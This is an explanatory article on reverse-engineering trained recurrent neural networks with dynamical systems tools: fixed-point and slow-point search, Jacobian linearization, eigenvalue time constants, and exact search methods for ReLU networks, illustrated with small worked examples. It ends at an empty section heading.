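# Reverse-engineering recurrent neural networks with dynamical systems analysis

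## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network with feedback connections. It processes a sequence one item at a time, combining each new item with a vector carried over from the previous step. This vector, called the state or hidden state, contains the activations of all the network's units at that moment. Engineers have used RNNs for translation, sentiment analysis and forecasting, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. In both cases, a training algorithm adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are right, but this doesn't explain how the trained network does its task.

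One way to understand a trained recurrent neural network (RNN) is to treat it as a dynamical system. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules that determine how their values change over time. In an RNN, the variables are the activations and the rule is the trained update. The analyst looks for where the state comes to rest, where it drifts slowly, and how inputs move it. Most of the mathematics is ordinary linear algebra, but it is hard to apply to a nonlinear system that has hundreds of dimensions and that no person designed.

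### The update rule

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks of four architectures on each of three tasks. One equation covers all of them:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $t$ is the time step, $h_t$ is the state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the input at that step, and $F$ is a nonlinear function whose weights stay fixed after training. A linear readout, $y_t = W^{out}h_t + b^{out}$, maps the state to the output. Since $F$ is the same at every step, anything the network retains about earlier inputs must be stored in $h$.

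The simplest architecture is the "vanilla" RNN:

$$h_t = f(W^{hh}h_{t-1} + W^{hx}x_t + b^h)$$

The matrix $W^{hh}$ holds the recurrent weights from every unit to every unit, $W^{hx}$ holds the weights from the input to the units, and $b^h$ is a vector of constant offsets, or biases. The function $f$ acts on each unit separately. It is usually the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, or the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

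The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds two sets of valves:

$$r = \sigma(W^{rh}h_{t-1} + W^{rx}x_t + b^r)$$

$$g = \sigma(W^{gh}h_{t-1} + W^{gx}x_t + b^g)$$

$$c = f(W^{ch}(r \cdot h_{t-1}) + W^{cx}x_t + b^c)$$

$$h_t = g \cdot h_{t-1} + (1-g) \cdot c$$

The $W$s and $b$s are again weights and biases, the dots denote unit-by-unit multiplication, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps numbers to between 0 and 1. The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $c$. The update gate $g$ then blends the old state with the candidate. A unit keeps its old value almost unchanged when $g$ is close to 1 and takes the candidate's value when $g$ is close to 0.

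A long short-term memory network (LSTM) passes two vectors from one time step to the next, an internal cell state and an output. Its full state is the two vectors concatenated, so an analysis of the output alone leaves out half of the state.

Neuroscience models often run in continuous time. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, the 2013 paper whose method most later work follows, used networks of this form:

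$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + W\phi(h) + Bx$$

The left side is the velocity of the state. The term $-h$ makes activity decay, $W$ feeds the units' firing rates $\phi(h)$ back into the network, and $B$ brings in the input.

### State space, and a network with one unit

The network's state is a point in a state space with one axis per state variable, and running the network traces a trajectory through that space. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) introduce the idea with a frictionless pendulum in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*. The pendulum's position and velocity determine its future motion, so its state space is a plane, and each steady swing traces a closed loop in that plane. Pushing the pendulum moves its state onto a different trajectory.

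A network with one tanh unit, no bias and no input is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. Its update is $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1})$, where $w$ is the only weight.

When $w = 0.5$, every starting value shrinks towards zero. Zero is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, and it is an attractor, because nearby states converge to it.

With $w = 2$, zero is still a fixed point, but a state of 0.01 becomes 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps growing until it settles near 0.96. A negative starting state settles near −0.96. The unit now has two attractors with a repelling fixed point (a repeller) between them. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states that end up there, and the repeller marks the boundary between the two basins. Such a unit can store one bit. If an input is added inside the tanh and the state starts at −0.96, a one-step pulse of +3 raises the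 state to about 0.8, across the boundary, and it then climbs to 0.96 with no further input. A one-step pulse of +1 raises it only to −0.72, and it returns to −0.96.

With $w = -2$ the state changes sign at every step and ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96. This is a limit cycle, a closed trajectory that the network repeats, and here it has only two states. In continuous time a limit cycle needs at least two dimensions, because the state has to move around a loop.

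A saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, also needs two dimensions. For example, two unconnected units with $w = 2$ and $w = 0.5$ have a saddle at (0, 0), which repels along the first axis and attracts along the second. Sussillo and Barak point out that a saddle with a single unstable direction can draw in states from a large volume of state space through its many stable directions and send them to two different attractors. This makes it a natural place for a network to make a decision.

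### The Jacobian and the two stability rules

In one dimension, a fixed point attracts nearby states if the slope of the update function there is between −1 and 1. For the tanh unit, the slope at a fixed point is $w(1-h^2)$. With $w = 2$, the slope at the fixed point at zero is 2, so a small displacement doubles at each step. At the fixed points near ±0.96, the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

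With many units the Jacobian $J$ takes the place of the slope. Its entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of unit $i$'s next value with respect to unit $j$'s current value. Close to a fixed point $h^*$ the network follows, to a good approximation, a linear system:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

Linearization replaces the network with this system near $h^*$. Multiplying an eigenvector of $J$ by $J$ scales it by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, and flips it if $\lambda$ is negative. A displacement $b$ along an eigenvector therefore becomes $\lambda^t b$ after $t$ steps. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together are called a mode. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and for each pair the displacement rotates in a plane as it grows or decays.

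In continuous time the Jacobian is the derivative of the velocity, and a displacement evolves as $e^{\lambda t}$. That changes the test for stability:

| Along the mode, a displacement | Discrete steps | Continuous time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| decays | magnitude of λ below 1 | real part of λ below 0 |
| neither decays nor grows | magnitude exactly 1 | real part exactly 0 |
| grows | magnitude above 1 | real part above 0 |

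A fixed point is stable if every mode decays, and it is a saddle if some decay and others grow. The discrete-time and continuous-time criteria are easy to confuse when reading across papers. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, a mode halves at every step in a GRU but grows exponentially in a continuous-time model. Simulating the continuous model with a small time step $\Delta t$ turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $1 + \lambda\Delta t$, so the same slow mode has an eigenvalue close to zero in continuous time and close to one in discrete time.

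Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example simple enough to check by hand, with velocities $\dot{h}_1 = (1-h_1^2)h_2$ and $\dot{h}_2 = h_1/2 - h_2$. Both velocities are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), and its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points, both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

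The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this use of linearization. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) explains that, near a fixed point, the theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves in qualitatively the same way as its linearization, provided that no eigenvalue lies exactly on the stability boundary. This condition is a problem for studying networks that store a continuous quantity, because they would ideally have an eigenvalue on that boundary. For example, if the tanh is removed from the one-unit network and $w = 1$, every value is a fixed point and the unit can store any number. When a nonlinear network has an eigenvalue on the boundary, the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether its state stays where it is. The guarantee also holds only near the fixed point. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with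 the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with three fixed points, where linear systems describe the flow well near each point and badly further out.

### From designed attractors to trained networks

Theoretical neuroscientists worked with attractors long before they had trained networks to analyze. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. If each memory is an attractor, in this case a stable state, a network that starts near it will settle into it. Hopfield's units are either on or off, and the weight between two units is the number of memories in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. In simulations, recall worked well up to about 0.15 memories per unit. The network also had stable states that were not stored memories. With 30 units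 and five memories, about 85% of runs from random starts ended in a stored memory or its mirror image, and about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

A memory for a continuous value needs a continuum of stable states. In *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), H. S. Seung reinterpreted existing data on the circuit in the brainstem and cerebellum that remembers horizontal eye position. He hypothesized that the circuit's persistent activity patterns form an attractive line of fixed points in state space, now called a line attractor. Positive feedback can produce such a line, but Khona and Fiete stress that networks of near-linear units need fine tuning, because the feedback must precisely cancel the natural decay of activity. For example, the linear unit above loses half of its stored value in 69 steps at $w = 0.99$, and its value grows without limit at $w = 1.01$.

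Hopfield and Seung each started with a mechanism and worked out how a network could implement it. Khona and Fiete call this the inverse problem, which is to find weights that produce given attractors. The forward problem is to find the attractors that given weights produce. Training solves the inverse problem automatically and leaves the analyst with the forward one. If the weights are symmetric, meaning that the two units in each pair influence each other equally, an energy function gives the attractors analytically. Training seldom produces symmetric weights, so the analyst usually has to search for the attractors numerically.

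Sussillo and Barak noted in 2013 that supervised training specifies what function a network should perform but not how. On Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks* page, Barak's laboratory compares this problem to roughly understanding the laws of evolution without understanding the biology of a specific organism. The same openness also made trained networks attractive to neuroscientists, because a mechanism that nobody had built into a network could serve as a new hypothesis about the brain.

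### Why single units seldom reveal the mechanism

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) show the limits of studying a network one unit at a time. They trained two monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of moving dots, depending on a cue, and analysed 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit recordings from in and around the frontal eye field. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of the upcoming choice, the cue, the motion and the colour. A few responded to only one variable, but they did not form a separate class. Across the whole population, the four variables produced distinct patterns in one monkey. The same was true in the other monkey, except that the patterns for colour and choice were not separable from each other. Mante and colleagues then trained an RNN on an analogous task and looked for its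 mechanism in the population state too.

A network of two linear units shows how recordings of single units can mislead. Each unit's next value is three-quarters of its own current value plus a quarter of the other's, and the units start at 2 and 0. The next states are (1.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.75), and the pair approaches (1, 1). The sum of the two values stays at 2, while their difference halves at every step. The network therefore has one mode that stores a number and one that decays, and both modes involve both units. Recorded alone, the first unit would look like a leaky memory and the second like a signal building up, but neither is a good description of the network.

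In some networks, individual units are informative. Khona and Fiete describe winner-take-all networks, in which separate groups of units excite themselves and inhibit the rest, so each stable state has its own group of active units. But in most Hopfield-like networks, the stable states share many of their active units, and the units don't form clear groups.

The states of hundreds of units can't be plotted together directly, so researchers usually reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of states varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. *JEDI* (2026), a paper on inferring neural dynamics, follows the common practice of fitting PCA to the states that the network visits and projecting the fixed points onto the same axes. A few axes often capture most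 of the variance. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden units to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents. Four components captured 95% of the variance in the vanilla and GRU networks, and five captured as much in the LSTM.

The variance a dimension explains is a poor guide to its importance. In a 1,000-unit memory network that Sussillo and Barak analysed, the first three principal components show the stored memories clearly, but the input pulses that switch between them lie in other dimensions. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend using two- and three-dimensional plots for intuition only, and doing quantitative analysis in enough dimensions to cover nearly all of the variance. For the same reason, analysts compute the Jacobian in the full state space and use PCA to plot the result.

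### The order of work

The procedure has kept the same basic form since 2013. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of models of movement, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, both describe its core as finding fixed points and then linearizing the dynamics around them. A full study has six steps.

1. Fix the input condition. Fixed points belong to a network together with a constant input. Hold the input of the one-bit unit at +1, and two of its three fixed points disappear, so that even a state starting at −0.96 ends up close to 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues hold inputs that define the condition, such as a context cue, at their actual value and set fluctuating inputs to zero.
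2. Find the fixed points and slow points by numerical search. Simply running the network until it settles will not find the saddles.
3. Linearize around each point and compute the modes.
4. Name the mechanism: work out from the arrangement of the points, their modes and the effect of the inputs how the network gets from input to output.
5. Compare networks with other random starting weights and other architectures, to learn whether the mechanism belongs to the task or to one training run.
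6. Test the explanation by intervening. Sussillo and Barak, having proposed that a saddle governs the switch between two memories, raised the size of the input pulse in small increments. The trajectory passed closer and closer to the saddle, and then the network switched.

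## Finding fixed points and slow points

Holding a network's input constant and letting it run finds attractors, but not saddles. In the earlier two-variable system, with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin, a displacement along the saddle's stable mode shrinks, but one along its unstable mode grows as $e^{0.37t}$. Almost every trajectory that approaches the saddle therefore leaves it for one of the attractors. Running the system backwards in time finds repellers, because it turns them into attractors. At a saddle, it only swaps the stable and unstable modes, so the state escapes along the mode that was previously stable. Sussillo and Barak therefore used optimization instead of simulation.

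### Minimizing the speed

Let $v(h)$ be the velocity of the state. In a continuous-time network this is $dh/dt$, and in a discrete-time network it is $F(h,x)-h$, the change over one step. (Sussillo and Barak use the letter $F$ for the velocity itself.) Their method minimizes the function

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|v(h)|^2$$

This is half the squared speed, which is also the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. The search goes as follows:

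1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Draw a random subset of these states as starting points.
3. From each start, minimize $q$ by changing the state, with the weights and the input held constant.
4. Discard end points whose $q$ is above a chosen cutoff, and merge those that nearly coincide.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and classify the point by its eigenvalues.

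Saddles are no harder to find this way than attractors. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the velocity (in discrete time, the Jacobian of the update minus the identity matrix). At a small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point, $v \approx J\delta$, so $q \approx \tfrac{1}{2}|J\delta|^2$. Unless $J$ has a zero eigenvalue, $q$ grows in every direction whatever the signs of the eigenvalues, so the fixed point is a strict local minimum of $q$.

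In the two-variable system, a simulation that starts at (0.2, 0.1) ends at the attractor (1, ½), but gradient descent on $q$ from the same state ends at the saddle. Descent from (0.8, 0.4) reaches the attractor because a ridge in $q$ at about $h_1 = 0.64$ separates the two starting states. Each descent finds at most one point, so the method has to be run from many starting states.

An optimizer can also stop at places that aren't fixed points. The gradient of $q$ is $J^{T}v$, which can vanish in three ways. The velocity $v$ can be zero, which makes the state a fixed point. Every entry of $J$ can be zero, which is very unlikely in a large network. Or $v$ can be nonzero but in a direction that $J^{T}$ maps to zero. This last condition is much easier to meet, and Sussillo and Barak find that it accounts for most local minima in RNNs.

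If $J^{T}v = 0$ for a nonzero $v$, then $J$ has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which in discrete time means an eigenvalue of exactly one for the update. A perfect memory would have the same eigenvalue, so an analyst who looks at the eigenvalues without checking $q$ could mistake a point where the search failed for a memory.

### Ghosts

Some local minima of $q$ are worth keeping, though. Sussillo and Barak show why with a second two-variable system:

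$$\dot{h}_1 = h_2 - (h_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a), \qquad \dot{h}_2 = h_1 - h_2$$

Setting both velocities to zero gives $h_1 = h_2$ and $(h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 = -a$. When $a$ is negative, there are two solutions, a saddle and an attractor. They merge at $a = 0$, and when $a$ is positive there are no fixed points. But if $a$ is only slightly above zero, $q$ still has a local minimum, the "ghost" of the vanished pair, at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2} + a/2)$. Both velocities there are $-a/2$, so $q = a^2/4$.

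The Jacobian at the ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). It maps (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, −1) to (−2, 2), so its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. (The preprint and the journal version of Sussillo and Barak both misprint the second as −√2.) Nearby states quickly collapse onto a line in the direction (1, 1) and then drift slowly along it. Passing the ghost takes roughly $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ time units, or about 63 when $a = 0.01$ and about 630 when $a = 0.0001$. On a task that lasts ten time units, a network could use either ghost as if it were a fixed point.

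A ghost is one example of a slow point. Sussillo and Barak argue that any state with a small enough $q$ is a candidate for linearization, whether or not it is a minimum. Few tasks need infinite memory, and with some noise nobody could tell a very slow point from a fixed one. The linear system around a slow point $h_s$ has an extra constant term:

$$\dot{\delta} = J\delta + v(h_s)$$

The linear description around a slow point $h_s$ is useful where $J\delta$ is larger than both the constant drift $v(h_s)$ and the curvature terms that linearization leaves out. The displacement $\delta$ therefore has to be large enough for the drift to be negligible, but small enough for the curvature terms to be negligible too.

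### Choosing the input, the starts and the cutoff

A network's fixed points and slow points depend on its input. For networks that receive brief pulses, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero to study what happens between pulses. They also trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, with a constant input that selects the frequency. They ran the search at each of the 51 input values and found fixed points that don't exist without that input. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, generally use either zero, as the average input, or the constant value that signals the context. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) also uses zero, though this is a less obvious choice for a network that reads a new word at every step.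 For such networks, the search is worth repeating with a few typical inputs.

The number of starts varies just as much. The 2020 sentiment study used 10,000 visited states, while Sussillo and Barak used 600 for a 1,000-unit flip-flop memory and found 26 distinct fixed points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starts for each of two rhythms, consisting of the average state during the rhythm and five copies of it with a little noise. Six nearly identical starts can reveal a nearby fixed point, but very little about the rest of the state space. No number of starts guarantees a complete list, but a reasonable check is to repeat the search with new starts until it finds no new points.

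The choice of starting points also affects which fixed points the search finds. A network with stable memories spends most of its time near attractors, so states sampled at random times may include few from the transitions between memories, where the saddles are. Before sampling, Sussillo and Barak drove their flip-flop network through every possible transition.

The cutoff is the hardest setting to compare across papers. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) looks for fixed points in models fitted to neural activity and accepts far faster states than most other work does. By contrast, Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop network. The table also includes the default settings of canns, a Python library with its own fixed-point finder.

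| Search | Function minimized | Starts | Cutoff or tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sussillo and Barak, flip-flop memory | ½\|v\|² | 600 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Sussillo and Barak, slow points in a moving-average network | ½\|v\|² | 200 per cutoff | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ |
| *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* | ½\|v\|² | 1,024 | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| canns, default settings | ½\|v\|² | 1,024 | 10⁻⁸ |
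| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | \|v\|² | 6 per rhythm | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The same value of $q$ can correspond to different speeds, depending on how $q$ is defined. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) divides the squared speed by the number of units, which for a network of 1,000 units gives a value 500 times smaller than ½|v|². The time step also matters. If a continuous-time model takes steps of 0.1 time units, its change per step is a tenth of its velocity, so $q$ computed from the steps is a hundred times smaller than $q$ computed from the velocity.

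A cutoff on $q$ is easier to judge when converted into a distance. A state with a given $q$ moves at speed $\sqrt{2q}$, which is about 0.014 per time unit for $q = 10^{-4}$ and 0.00014 for $q = 10^{-8}$. Over 30 time units at constant speed, the first state drifts by about 0.4 and the second by about 0.004. Whether that drift is negligible depends on how far apart the network keeps the states it has to distinguish. Rounding error also limits how low the cutoff can be. In single precision, with 1,000 units whose activations are near 1, rounding error alone can bring $q$ to about $10^{-12}$, so a cutoff of $10^{-30}$ is out of reach.

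### How the search goes wrong

The cutoff can qualitatively change what the search finds. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of its last two input pulses, which requires it to remember two continuous values. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, the search returns a two-dimensional sheet of slow points (a slow manifold). With a very strict cutoff, it returns only two points, with $q$ around 10⁻²¹, and they say even these may be ghosts. The sheet shows how the network stores its values, but an analyst also needs the two points to see which way those values eventually drift.

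Sussillo and Barak found both by starting simulations on the sheet and running them for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. In a further test, they replaced the network with linear systems around 2,000 slow points, which they selected using a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter cutoff would have made the linear approximations more accurate but covered less of the sheet.

When looking for slow points, Sussillo and Barak stopped each descent as soon as $q$ fell below the cutoff. The location of each slow point therefore depends on the cutoff and on where the descent started, and the number of points mostly reflects the number of starts. The number also depends on the rule for merging duplicates. canns merges points within a distance of 0.001, while the 2023 study of neural activity merges them within a distance of 1. On a continuous sheet, either rule gives a finite list,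 but the number of points in it doesn't mean much.

Another common problem is that an optimizer can leave the region where it started and find a fixed point far from any state the network visits. Such a point may be real but irrelevant to how the network behaves. For the four slowest sine waves, Sussillo and Barak found two fixed points, one in the middle of the oscillation and one outside the trajectory. They set aside the outer one because a single central point was enough to explain the other 47 frequencies.

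By default, canns removes points that are unusually far away, but distance alone is a poor reason to reject a point. The central points in the sine-wave network are far from the trajectories, but linearization around them predicts the frequencies well. When Sussillo and Barak checked the linear approximation, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 trajectories.

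Smith and colleagues note that the standard search returns a collection of points without linking them to particular states, so even a complete list would not show which point to linearize around. When they used the nearest point and ran the linear system forward, errors built up until the trajectory diverged, so they could use it to predict only one step at a time. Instead, they train a second network alongside the RNN to map each state to a nearby fixed or slow point. This removes the separate search and gives linear approximations that stay accurate over whole trials. But the extra training terms also affect the RNN, so the method doesn't work for networks that have already been trained.

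### FixedPointFinder

Most analysts don't need to write the search themselves because they can use FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that Matthew Golub and David Sussillo published in 2018. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it works with PyTorch and TensorFlow and accepts any differentiable function that maps an input and a state to the next state. The user supplies the starting states and either one constant input or a separate input for each starting state. For an LSTM, each starting state must include both the hidden state and the cell state. The toolbox returns the points it finds, their Jacobians and a record of each optimization.

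The toolbox's main example trains a 16-unit LSTM on the three-bit flip-flop task and finds eight stable fixed points with saddles between them. The toolbox used to come with tests on networks whose fixed points were already known, but package upgrades in 2022 and 2023 broke them. New users would benefit from first trying it on a small system they can solve by hand.

### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

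For networks with ReLU units, it is possible to avoid numerical minimization. Each ReLU unit is linear on either side of its threshold, so $M$ such units divide the state space into up to $2^M$ regions, and within each region the network is exactly linear apart from a constant:

$$h_t = W_\Omega h_{t-1} + b$$

Here $W_\Omega$ is the weight matrix for region $\Omega$. Setting $h_t = h_{t-1}$ gives one candidate per region:

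$$h^* = (I - W_\Omega)^{-1} b$$

The candidate is a true fixed point if it lies inside the region whose equation produced it. Otherwise, it is "virtual", and that region has no fixed point.

A one-unit network with the update $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + \max(h_{t-1}, 0) + b$ has two regions, with slope 1.5 above zero and 0.5 below. If $b = -1$, the candidate fixed points are 2 for the upper region and −2 for the lower. Each lies in its own region, so both are fixed points, and 2 is a repeller while −2 is an attractor. If $b = 0.01$, the candidates are −0.02 for the upper region and 0.02 for the lower. Each lies outside its own region, so both are virtual and the network has no fixed points.

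With 100 units there are about $10^{30}$ regions, far too many to check one by one. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points) that avoids this exhaustive search. It picks a region at random, solves for the candidate and checks where the candidate lies. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI moves to the region that contains it and tries again. In the one-unit network with $b = 0.01$, these moves would alternate between the two regions forever, so SCYFI restarts at random after a set number of moves.

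In tests on networks with one known fixed point, the number of regions that SCYFI had to examine usually grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly. Eisenmann and colleagues can't yet fully explain why SCYFI works so well. The points it finds are exact, but a finite run can miss some.

SCYFI also finds cycles, which minimizing $q$ can't do because $q$ can be large at the states in a cycle. For example, the one-unit tanh network with $w = -2$ ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96, and $q$ is about 1.8 at both states. Eisenmann and colleagues used SCYFI on a network with $2^{20}$ regions that they had trained on recordings from a spiking neuron. The neuron's spiking corresponded to a stable 39-step cycle in the network.

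For low-rank networks, whose internal dynamics occupy only a few dimensions, a search can be guaranteed to find every fixed point. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, prove that a network with $N$ ReLU units and rank $R$ can reach at most $\sum_{r=0}^{R}\binom{N}{r}$ linear regions, which is 5,051 for 100 units and rank 2. Solving for a fixed point in each region finds all of them. When Pals and colleagues allowed SCYFI the same number of matrix inversions on a network with 17 fixed points, it generally missed some. They add that SCYFI would be faster in some theoretical cases.

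Exact search finds only fixed points and cycles. The one-unit network with $b = 0.01$ has a ghost near zero, where its state moves by only 0.01 per step, but solving the equations for its two regions doesn't reveal it. The method also breaks down when $I - W_\Omega$ has no inverse, as happens in a region with a continuum of fixed points. Minimizing $q$ is therefore still useful for a network that stores continuous values, even if all its units are ReLUs. The exact method isn't available for tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

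*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, October 2026) uses exact search to simplify networks. Its networks have 20 units, some of them ReLUs and the rest linear. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 regions, few enough to solve the fixed-point equation in every one. A region whose equation has a unique solution holds at most one fixed point, so a network with $Q$ isolated fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions and therefore at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLUs.

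Tamura and Tanaka first train a network with ten ReLUs and find its fixed points. They then look for ReLUs they can make linear, which merges neighbouring regions, and reject any change that would merge regions with different fixed points. Finally, they retrain the smaller network, using the larger one's weights as a starting point and its activity as a guide. For three-bit memory with six ReLUs, this method succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 29% for training a network of that size directly. It did much less well on some chaotic systems, raising the success rate only from 3% to 8% for the hardest of the simulated Chua circuits.

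Among the successful three-bit networks, the retrained ones had only about 41% of the saddles that an idealized memory would have midway between its stored states. With a numerical search, it would be hard to know whether the other saddles didn't exist or the search had failed to find them. Tamura and Tanaka solved for fixed points in every region at zero input, including regions that no trajectory visits, and skipped only those without a unique solution. The low figure therefore mostly reflects the networks themselves, which can hold three bits reliably without having saddles in the expected places.

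## Reading a mechanism from the linearized dynamics

After finding a fixed point, we can work out how inputs move the state near it and how long their effects last. Including the input in the linearization gives a formula for the response to any sequence of inputs.

### The linearized update

Suppose that $h^*$ is a fixed point when the input is $x^*$, so that $F(h^*,x^*)=h^*$. Let $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ and $\Delta x_t = x_t - x^*$ be the displacements of the state and the input. A Taylor expansion that keeps only the first-order terms gives

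$$h_t \approx F(h^*,x^*) + J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,\Delta x_t$$

Here $J_{rec}$ is the Jacobian of the update, called the recurrent Jacobian to distinguish it from the input Jacobian $J_{inp}$, which contains the next state's derivatives with respect to the input. Subtracting $h^*$ from both sides and setting $x^*=0$ leaves

$$\Delta h_t = J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

In a vanilla RNN, $J_{rec} = DW^{hh}$ and $J_{inp} = DW^{hx}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes at the fixed point. A tanh unit near ±1 has a slope close to zero, so it hardly responds to small changes in its input.

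Each step multiplies the existing displacement by $J_{rec}$ and adds the effect of the new input. An input $x$ that arrived $k$ steps ago therefore contributes $J_{rec}^k J_{inp}x$ to the current state, and the contributions of different inputs simply add up. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* splits each contribution into modes:

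$$J_{rec}^k J_{inp}x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a \cdot J_{inp}x)$$

Here $r_a$ is an ordinary (right) eigenvector of $J_{rec}$. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ satisfies $\ell_a J_{rec} = \lambda_a \ell_a$ and is scaled so that $\ell_a \cdot r_a = 1$. The scalar $\ell_a \cdot J_{inp}x$ is the amount of the input that enters the mode, $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the direction in state space along which the network stores it.

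The left and right eigenvectors can be very different. In a network of two linear units where $J_{rec}$ has rows (1, ½) and (0, ½) and each input goes straight to its own unit, the mode with eigenvalue 1 has $r = (1, 0)$ and $\ell = (1, 1)$. Only the first unit stores anything in the long run, but inputs to both units contribute equally to what it stores. An input of (0, 1) takes the state through (½, ½) and (¾, ¼) towards (1, 0). An input of (1, −1) drives the first unit directly, but $\ell \cdot x = 0$, so the state halves at every step and decays to zero. Someone who looked only at $r$ would expect the network to remember (1, −1) and ignore (0, 1).

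*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* reports that some trained networks, which integrate one of two inputs depending on a cue, ignore the irrelevant input because the cue rotates their leading left eigenvector to be orthogonal to it. Their leading right eigenvector stays fixed across contexts.

### Time constants

A displacement along a mode decays as $|\lambda|^k$. Setting this equal to $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the mode's time constant in steps:

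$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

After $\tau$ steps, a decaying mode has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 gives about 1,000. For a growing mode, $\tau$ is the time a displacement takes to grow by a factor of $e$. In continuous time, the time constant is one over the absolute value of the eigenvalue's real part.

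A mode's time constant should be compared with the length of the task. After 100 steps, a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 has decayed to almost nothing, while one with eigenvalue 0.999 retains 90% of its initial size. But when an eigenvalue is close to one, the time constant is very sensitive to small errors in it. Changing the eigenvalue from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles $\tau$ from 500 steps to 1,000, and adding another 0.001 makes it infinite. A claim that a network's memory lasts for thousands of steps should therefore come with a simulation of that length.

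### Two linearizations of the same network

Some papers take the state to be the units' net inputs, before the nonlinearity, and others take it to be their outputs. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after*, show how the two versions are related. If $W$ is the recurrent weight matrix and $u$ is the external input to each unit, the linearized systems are:

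| State | Recurrent matrix | Effective input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| net inputs | $WD$ | $u$ |
| outputs | $DW$ | $Du$ |

The two matrices have the same eigenvalues and describe the same trajectories. Multiplying a right eigenvector by $D$ converts it from net inputs to outputs, and dividing a left eigenvector by $D$ does the same. Each mode receives the same amount of input in both versions.

The choice between net inputs and outputs still affects the interpretation. A context cue that changes the units' slopes changes the effective input $Du$ but not $u$. Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues linearized the net inputs in their 2013 study, and so did not study whether context changes the effective input. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses outputs instead, with the continuous-time Jacobian $-I + DW$. It's worth checking which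 variable each paper used before concluding that two papers disagree about whether context acts on the input or on the left eigenvector.

### The sine-wave generator

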